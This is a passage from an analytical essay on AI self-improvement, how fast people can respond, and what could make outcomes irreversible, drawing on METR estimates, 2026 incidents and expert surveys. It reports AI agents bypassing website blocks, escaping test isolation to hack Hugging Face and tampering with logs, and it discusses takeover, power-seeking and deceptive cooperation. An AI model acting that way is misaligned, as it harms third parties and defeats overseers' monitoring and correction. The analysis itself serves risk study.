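METR's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claim, using Cunningham and colleagues' condition and their figure of 4.5 index points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If returns to research, r, are 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research productivity. Anthropic's models gained about 26 points a year, equivalent to 5.8 doublings of efficiency, so research productivity would also have had to double 5.8 times a year. The table shows how far short the loop falls under different estimates of how much AI has actually raised research productivity.

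| Gain in research productivity from AI | Times stronger the loop must be if r = 1 | If r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (AI's part of METR's acceleration) | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 2-fold (the minimum in Kwa's models) | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic engineers' earlier estimate) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 12-fold (the October polls) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A number below 1 means that the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people and chips. Only one cell in the table is below 1. It combines the polls that METR considers very weak evidence with the higher value of r, which follows from Cunningham and colleagues' condition if algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year. With r at 1, the first two rows fall within Naam's range of five to ten. METR's acceleration and Naam's scepticism can therefore both be right, because research can go twice as fast with AI's help while the loop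 is still several times too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

The calculation is crude, because it assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's and that Anthropic's earlier trend is the right baseline. It favors the loop in one respect, because the productivity figures count all the help AI provides, including help it was already providing before the year began. The 1.7-fold row is probably too pessimistic, since productivity has to rise by more than the speed of progress when ideas are getting harder to find or researchers have to wait for experiments.

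A single year's average also can't show whether the loop is strengthening. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025, and saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently. If each new model helps research more than the last, the loop could cross the threshold later even though it fell short in 2026. Testing this would require seeing whether progress keeps accelerating after growth in staff and computing power levels off, but Anthropic was still adding people.

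Short of that, the most useful figure would be how fast the company's algorithmic efficiency has risen relative to its research effort, because that ratio determines r and therefore which column of the table applies. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but they are redacted. McCandlish wrote in November that Anthropic planned, in the coming weeks, to publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

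## Whether people could respond in time

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed doesn't show whether people could keep up with it. The claim that AI could improve faster than humans can respond compares two lengths of time. One is how long capability takes to change enough to matter. The other is how long people take to notice the change, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If a measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, then during a delay it grows by a factor of

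2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A measure of AI progress doubles if people take one doubling time to respond, grows eightfold if they take three, and grows about a thousandfold if they take ten. This growth depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so halving the delay helps exactly as much as halving the speed of progress.

### An 84-day delay

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated blocks on a statistics website about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, 84 days later, on 10 September (Tom's Hardware, *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*). The company said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the later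 steps from documents a minister released to parliament.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team finds and records the breach | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | About 4 days |

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows about 1.6-fold in 84 days. If it doubled ten times as fast, about every 12 days, it would grow about 118-fold in the same period. These numbers illustrate how much could change during a delay and are not a forecast of capability. Nobody has observed a 12-day doubling time, and danger might not increase in proportion to task length.

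Most of the delay came before the Australian government knew there was anything to respond to. Once the email arrived, Services Australia took the site offline in less than six days. Even if capability had doubled every 12 days, it would have grown only about 1.4-fold in that time.

Much of the rest was avoidable. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The minister for the public service admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day. For security reasons, OpenAI's policy was to publish more slowly when an incident affected someone else. Security is a sensible reason to keep an unrepaired weakness from the public, but not from the website's owner.

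Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If a law takes a year to pass, the time horizon grows eightfold in the meantime at today's rate. If the time horizon doubled every 12 days, it would grow by a factor of about a billion in that year, though some limit on the technology would surely take effect first. Ordinary legislation could still work at today's rate, but at the faster rate it would have to be in force before the acceleration began.

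### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last, because that determines what people can do. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to debate, train experts, pass laws and correct their mistakes. A moderate one lasts months or years. People can react, but with little time to test new policies or build new institutions, they mostly have to adapt existing ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so only precautions taken beforehand can help. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than the other two.

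The central estimates from the takeoff models, about one to three years, fall in the moderate class. That leaves time for a company to change its plans or a government to issue emergency orders, but it would make slower responses difficult. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. If thirty years of developments arrived in three, a government that took two years to pass a law would face twenty years of change before it finished.

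### Warnings that people might see

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because many developers are competing to make money from whatever works. He therefore expected the world economy to double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which would be obvious to everyone. Governments would also see accidents involving weaker systems before they faced stronger ones.

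By 2026 there were many accidents to learn from. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most of these incidents caused no known harm.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) said the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, with some risk even in the next six to 12 months. He stressed that no quantitative model supports any particular probability. By then he had led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him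 as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. This is compatible with his 2018 argument, because a gradual takeoff can produce warnings without anyone acting on them.

Faster progress could also mean fewer warnings. People learned to live with cars and guns by encountering weaker versions first, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ord argues that self-improvement could prevent this by making the jump from one released model to the next much larger. If a company releases a model every six months and makes five years of progress in one year, each release contains two and a half years of progress instead of half a year.

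The public may not see the most important AI systems while companies are using them for their most important work. AI companies use new models in their own research first, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They add that existing laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. METR's evidence of a lasting acceleration also depended on models that Anthropic had not released.

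The time between internal use and release adds to the delay in the formula. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it and capability doubles every four months, the frontier is about 1.7 times as capable as the public products people judge by. If capability doubles every 12 days, the frontier is more than 170 times as capable.

### The warning of September 2026

The most prominent call for advance preparation is Chan and colleagues' paper. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The company executives signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

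They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, that the resulting feedback might overcome diminishing returns and other obstacles, and that progress would then outrun normal policymaking. They calculate that about a year and a half after full automation, progress could be ten times as fast as today, so that what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The calculation uses the standard equation for research with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Only about two of the nine would happen in the first half of that period, so people would have less warning than the 17 months suggests.

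The value of λ is questionable because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Jones introduced λ to represent duplicated effort, which would make it less than 1. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

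They also caution that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

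Their proposals shorten different parts of the response. To help governments notice an acceleration, companies would have to report much the same figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked them to publish. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards this voluntarily. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes OpenAI's version in December as "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

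To speed up decisions, governments would write emergency plans for several scenarios, rehearse them in war games, and agree with other countries to share information about incidents. To act quickly, they would need ways to pause particular AI workloads in data centres and to check that other countries were keeping to an agreement. Some experiments would have to run on computers with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also suggest slowing progress itself by limiting how much capability may increase in a given period.

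The paper mentions that a government could use these powers, through badly designed rules, to slow every company except one it favoured. Delay would also postpone medical and other benefits. It is also hard to decide when emergency measures should begin. Chan and colleagues leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, and METR could not narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration beyond a range of 1.3 to 3, even with access to internal data. If an emergency plan depends on such a figure, people could spend a long time arguing about whether the emergency has begun.

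### Developers have stopped before

AI companies halted some of their own work several times in 2026, which shows that stopping is possible. In July, OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test that they were supposed to take in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

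OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April.

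A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported a few days later that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

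A response time of five days would be fast enough for most purposes, even with a 12-day doubling time. But in nearly every case the company stopped because its systems had already broken out of or into something, and a loop can speed up without causing that kind of incident. OpenAI's pause on 7 August is a more encouraging exception. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company therefore acted on a threshold it had set in advance, before it had confirmed the danger.

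The pauses were also short, and each company stopped only its own work. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says that a slowdown would require agreement among only a small group, mainly company heads and the leaders of a couple of countries. He complains that the company heads will consider only steps that others take too. The pauses of 2026 show that his complaint is too sweeping for a halt of a few weeks, but a company would give up much more by stopping for a year.

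Christiano also warns that if a company stopped late, after building a very powerful system but before releasing it, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it, because security at the leading companies is too weak. A pause gives people more time only if nobody else can continue the stolen work.

### Slow adoption and faster defence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have much more time to respond than these calculations suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. A new method has no effect until someone turns it into a product, and the product has little effect until organisations change how they work. Organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity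 because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it. On this view, the time people have to respond depends on the doubling time of AI's effects on the world, which could be long even if capability grew fast.

This argument is strong for jobs, medicine and economic growth, but weaker for harm that needs no cooperation from the victim. Services Australia did not have to adopt anything for an OpenAI agent to enter its website. The self-improvement loop also does not depend on adoption by the wider economy, because the first users of a better AI researcher work for the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agency rated the impact of the Medicare breach as low, and that opening some files is far from having power over a country.

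They prefer to build society's resilience and adjust as problems appear. Zittrain tells the Harvard Gazette that he once praised a similar attitude, which he called the "procrastination principle", because it led to the internet and Wikipedia. He is much less certain that it suits AI. Learning from mistakes works when people can correct each one well before the next becomes much larger.

AI also speeds up defence. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as hacking, protection could improve as fast as the threat. In the Medicare case, AI might have helped most with the longest stage, which was finding the breach. OpenAI found it by looking back through records of billions of runs, and an AI monitor that checked each run as it happened might have caught the agent the same day. But reliable oversight by AI is still an unsolved problem, and the agents that attacked Hugging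 Face had tried to alter the evidence that a monitor would use.

A defence also has to reach the people who need it. In December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Standard versions already exist, but organisations still have to install them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to delay AI's effects, but it also delays defences like this one.

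In the Medicare case, even if detection and repair had been instant, 29 days would still have passed before OpenAI sent its email, and another day and a half before anyone read it. If capability doubled every 12 days, it would have grown almost sixfold in that time. Better AI would not have removed that part of the delay, but a rule requiring prompt notification and an inbox that someone watched could have.

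## What would make the outcome irreversible

A slow response does lasting damage only if people can't correct the mistake afterwards. Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach late, but it could still repair its website. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a correction is possible. If AI made fifty years of progress in one year and then leveled off, and people still controlled the data centres, the armies and the elections, they could spend the next fifty years dealing with the results. Slow changes can also be irreversible, as when hunters and imported animals wiped out the dodo over decades.

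Speed matters because it makes people more likely to reach a point of no return before they notice it. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and deliberation inside companies. He adds that self-improvement could let a single AI with bad goals deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. But something other than speed would have to make the result permanent.

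### Three obstacles to undoing an outcome

Some outcomes, such as extinction and the spread of information, are physically impossible to undo. If someone publishes a model's weights, its developer can ask everyone to delete their copies but can never confirm that they have. The same is true of a training method that a departing employee takes to a rival. A leak is a smaller loss than the others in this section because it removes only the option of secrecy. A leaked model also falls behind the most capable models, though it stays as dangerous as it was unless defences improve.

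Other outcomes could be undone, but only by causing harm that nobody would accept. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. It notes that AI relies on expensive, long-lived infrastructure, which creates inertia. A country could physically switch off the AI that ran its power grid, but if nobody remembered how to run the grid without it, people would die while engineers relearned the job.

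Finally, those in control may prevent others from undoing what they have done. A dictator could easily rewrite the constitution but doesn't want to, and the police stop anyone else from trying. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats this as one of the central cases of lock-in and therefore rejects definitions that require escape to be impossible, in favour of the one in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. That definition makes lock-in a matter of degree. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

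The kind of obstacle affects how long an outcome lasts. Extinction needs no upkeep, whereas a ruler has to keep defeating every challenger.

### From superintelligence to lost control

The usual argument that people would lose control starts from the claim that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, and that skill doesn't determine the goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of a strong chess program's scoring rule, the program will play to lose instead of to win, and it will search just as well as before.

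Some philosophers object to the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right. But it might not care, just as a con artist can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. A better objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show that the goals companies actually train into their systems will be bad.

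The argument also depends on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the claim that many different goals favour the same means. A system whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system that values none of them for their own sake, depending on the system and the limits placed on it. The system would not need to be conscious or hate anyone for this to happen. The claim is most convincing for systems with open-ended, long-term goals. A system that only has to answer one question within a fixed budget has little reason to seek power.

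If both claims hold, a system whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, but it would also need the ability to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki list the conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Intelligence alone would therefore not give the system control, as Luuk argued. In practice this is not very reassuring, because companies give their agents tools and internet access to make them useful.

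Another objection is that training may produce acceptable goals. El Louadi points out that today's models tend to flatter their users, which suggests too much deference rather than a drive for resources. He also claims that catastrophic failures have become far rarer each year with standard techniques, but he cites no measurements. The Hugging Face attack, eight months after he wrote this, is evidence that a system can seek power as a means of completing a narrow task, but not that it has a lasting ambition.

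Acceptable goals would also have to survive self-improvement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a guarantee that each AI system helps build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. It concludes that steering one system's behaviour is already difficult and that steering behaviour across many generations would presumably be even harder. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on acceptable goals and nobody caught the failures, the goals would have about a 61% chance of surviving 49 generations, the number in Chalmers's example. Testing between generations would improve the odds, but fast self-improvement would leave less time for it.

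### Extinction

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible outcome, but it is hard to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and that some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They might all fail against an AI with a reason to eliminate everyone, because it could keep looking for survivors, unlike an asteroid or a virus. A disaster that AI caused by accident would be less likely to kill everyone.

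Besides extinction, two other losses would be permanent. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have no influence over the long-term future and no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption isn't enough to establish that it could cause any of these three outcomes.

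Even human extinction might not permanently end civilisation on Earth. Forethought guesses that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would have a better than even chance of building a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. It puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. These are one writer's guesses about events with no precedent. They also apply less well if AI caused the extinction, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation and could prevent another species from replacing it.

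### Rule by systems with other goals

To make its control irreversible, a system would need goals that people reject, enough access to block their attempts to correct it, and a way to keep itself running. It wouldn't have to kill anyone. Keeping itself running might be the hardest part at first, because chips fail, power stations need repairs, and chip factories depend on skilled workers and a long chain of suppliers. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about seven years.

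An AI could pay, deceive or threaten people to mine, manufacture and repair what it needed. But as long as it needed them, they would have some leverage, as workers have under human rulers. That leverage would end if robots could do all of this work, so the point of no return could come years after a takeover. An AI able to plan ahead might also cooperate until it no longer needed people, in which case they would learn of the conflict only after losing their leverage.

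### Rulers who neither age nor lose their supporters

Human dictatorships end partly because dictators die, their successors want different things and their soldiers sometimes refuse orders. AI could remove all three limits. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on long-term AI risk, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* gave a fuller argument the following year.

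Forethought restates the argument using a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and consult the AGI in any dispute. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Whenever the working systems have learned enough that their goals might have drifted, the government loads the original AGI to check them. It could also still ask the AGI what the constitution was meant to require, which the United States can't do with its own constitution because the framers are dead.

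The plan works only if the government can give an AI exactly the goal it intends, which nobody can yet do reliably, and has enough power to keep rivals from interfering. Because this kind of entrenchment depends on aligning AI with people's intentions, better alignment methods would make it easier. The same methods would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which comes from failed alignment. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that a technique that could lock a principle such as state sovereignty into AI systems could also lock in malicious principles. The technique would also suppress the ability to modify an AI's goals, which many people consider essential for preventing accidents.

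An aspiring ruler might not already control a dominant state. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several routes to totalitarian rule through an AI-enabled coup, including better surveillance and AI systems with secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to favour one person or group. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, permanent loyalty would be much easier to obtain from AI supporters than from human ones. A ruler's control could also outlast their natural lifespan. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

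Entrenchment could also happen without a dictator. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty forever, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm their goals. Parents might be able to choose their children's values, and believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their faith. Forethought worries that moral progress, like scientific progress, may depend on new generations replacing old ones, and would stop if each generation designed the next to agree with it.

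### A slow loss of human influence

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion or an AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed enough living followers to spread them.

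If AI became a better and cheaper substitute in all these roles, people would lose this protection. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure. Governments that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live off oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their people. Norway is one exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

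Efforts to fix one system can weaken people's influence over another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic work, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

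Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe version of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than before but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Each AI might be doing what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

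In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes start conflicts, so a trend can branch or reverse. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI might itself cause some of the worst disruption. The local opposition that stopped data centre projects in 2026 supports his view that people won't simply go along with the change.

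Resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. For example, a strike has little effect on a company that employs no one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human institutions would gradually lose the capacity to contest decisions as governments moved resources to more visible problems. Recovery would then become too costly to be feasible, even though no one had planned that outcome.

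Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". This is the least secure part of their argument, because they give good reasons why influence would decline but fewer why it couldn't recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions may still keep the right to overrule them and the means to replace the system. The loss would become permanent only when people also lost those options, perhaps because automated police could suppress any attempt to use them.

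### How long an outcome could last

Outcomes described as permanent are claimed to last anywhere from a few generations to billions of years, and claims of longer duration need much stronger evidence. The table shows the probability that a regime survives if its chance of ending is the same every year.

| Chance of ending in any year | Survives 100 years | 1,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|
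| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year would very likely outlast everyone alive at its start and their grandchildren, but it would almost certainly end within a million years. No human institution is more than a few thousand years old, so the historical record is too short to show that a regime's yearly chance of ending would ever be as low as one in a million.

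*Eigenism* (2026), an essay on ethics for people and AI systems, argues that some chance of ruin always remains, so anything without a safeguard eventually disappears. AI systems face obsolescence, shifts in power between generations and the loss of the computers they run on. But the conclusion doesn't follow if the danger keeps shrinking. If a regime has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in its first year, and that chance falls by 1% of its value each year, the regime has about a 37% chance of never ending.

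Forethought gives reasons to expect such a decline. Advanced technology could help rulers prevent rebellions, avoid mistakes and protect themselves from changes in the environment. Once a society had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, new inventions would no longer disrupt it. The constant change seen throughout history doesn't rule out society eventually settling into a lasting state.

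Internal failure is harder to rule out. Computers can copy a file perfectly, so an AI's weights don't have to change over time, but its circumstances would. An AGI loaded from a thousand-year-old copy would have to apply its constitution to situations its makers never imagined, and two identical copies with different information might reach different conclusions.

Rival AI systems would make it harder for one ruler to control everything, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people, because the rivals could make a deal that excluded humans. Competition between companies and states also drives gradual disempowerment, so having many competing systems may make that outcome more likely.

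Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so permanent control isn't at issue. His timing is speculative, but he is right that no one can support a claim about eternity. The scenario doesn't depend on such a claim, because a few centuries under a government that nobody could remove would be irreversible for everyone who had a chance to prevent it.

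### Good outcomes can lock in too

The same mechanisms could also preserve good outcomes. An AI-enforced treaty might permanently prevent war between two countries. Forethought thinks both sides would probably want some treaties like this, though not necessarily permanent ones. A constitution could guarantee basic rights or forbid anyone from seizing absolute power.

It is hard to know what should be permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that human values are incomplete at any given time, so a system that makes today's values permanent would prevent people from acting on what they learn later. One alternative is to preserve a procedure for changing values instead of the values themselves, but someone would still have to decide who takes part. For example, if governments had made their voting rules permanent in 1800, almost all women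 would still be excluded from voting.

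## Whether an unlikely but irreversible outcome deserves study

People who work on this scenario often concede that it is unlikely but argue that a permanent disaster deserves attention anyway. Many AI researchers would not call it unlikely. Their estimates cover three events that are easy to confuse: an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence, and a catastrophe. Any of these could happen without the other two, so a catastrophe is not necessarily the least likely.

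### What researchers think of an explosion

The most detailed evidence on the intelligence explosion itself comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former staff of frontier AI companies and nine academics. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI quickly developing better AI, which would do the same even faster, until the process was beyond human comprehension and no longer needed people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

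None of the 25 people had to give a probability. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. At least 11 must therefore have doubted explosive growth and still ranked automated AI research among those risks.

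The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and reached ten others through contacts and recommendations. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff have seen more of the technology, but they also chose to work there, and we can't tell from the interviews which explains the difference.

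Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, asking about the three events separately. About 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, but only 6% thought superintelligence existed. Thirty percent found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. "Highly plausible" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and with 103 respondents the 30% figure could easily be off by nine percentage points even if the sample were random.

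### Surveys about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The group asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

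A typical researcher says 10%. Someone who wants to calculate an expected loss, and thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, should use the mean, which is nearly twice as high. The answers vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

AI Impacts published the survey answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The survey also probably under-represents frontier companies, because their staff now publish less at these venues.

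Nine out of ten people didn't reply, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this problem for the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed activists did not produce that figure. But people who have hardly thought about a question are unlikely to know the answer, and AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

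Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Individual warnings are even harder to compare because they cover different periods and make different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within ten years, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,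 according to some researchers*. If the risk were the same each year, Williams's figure would be about 33% a year and Hubinger's minimum about 1%.

Williams's condition matters because a low estimate of the risk may assume that people will act. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Such optimism isn't a reason to avoid regulation, because it depends on governments regulating.

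### Forecasting panels and the effect of wording

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

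Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few months or years. They also gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one.

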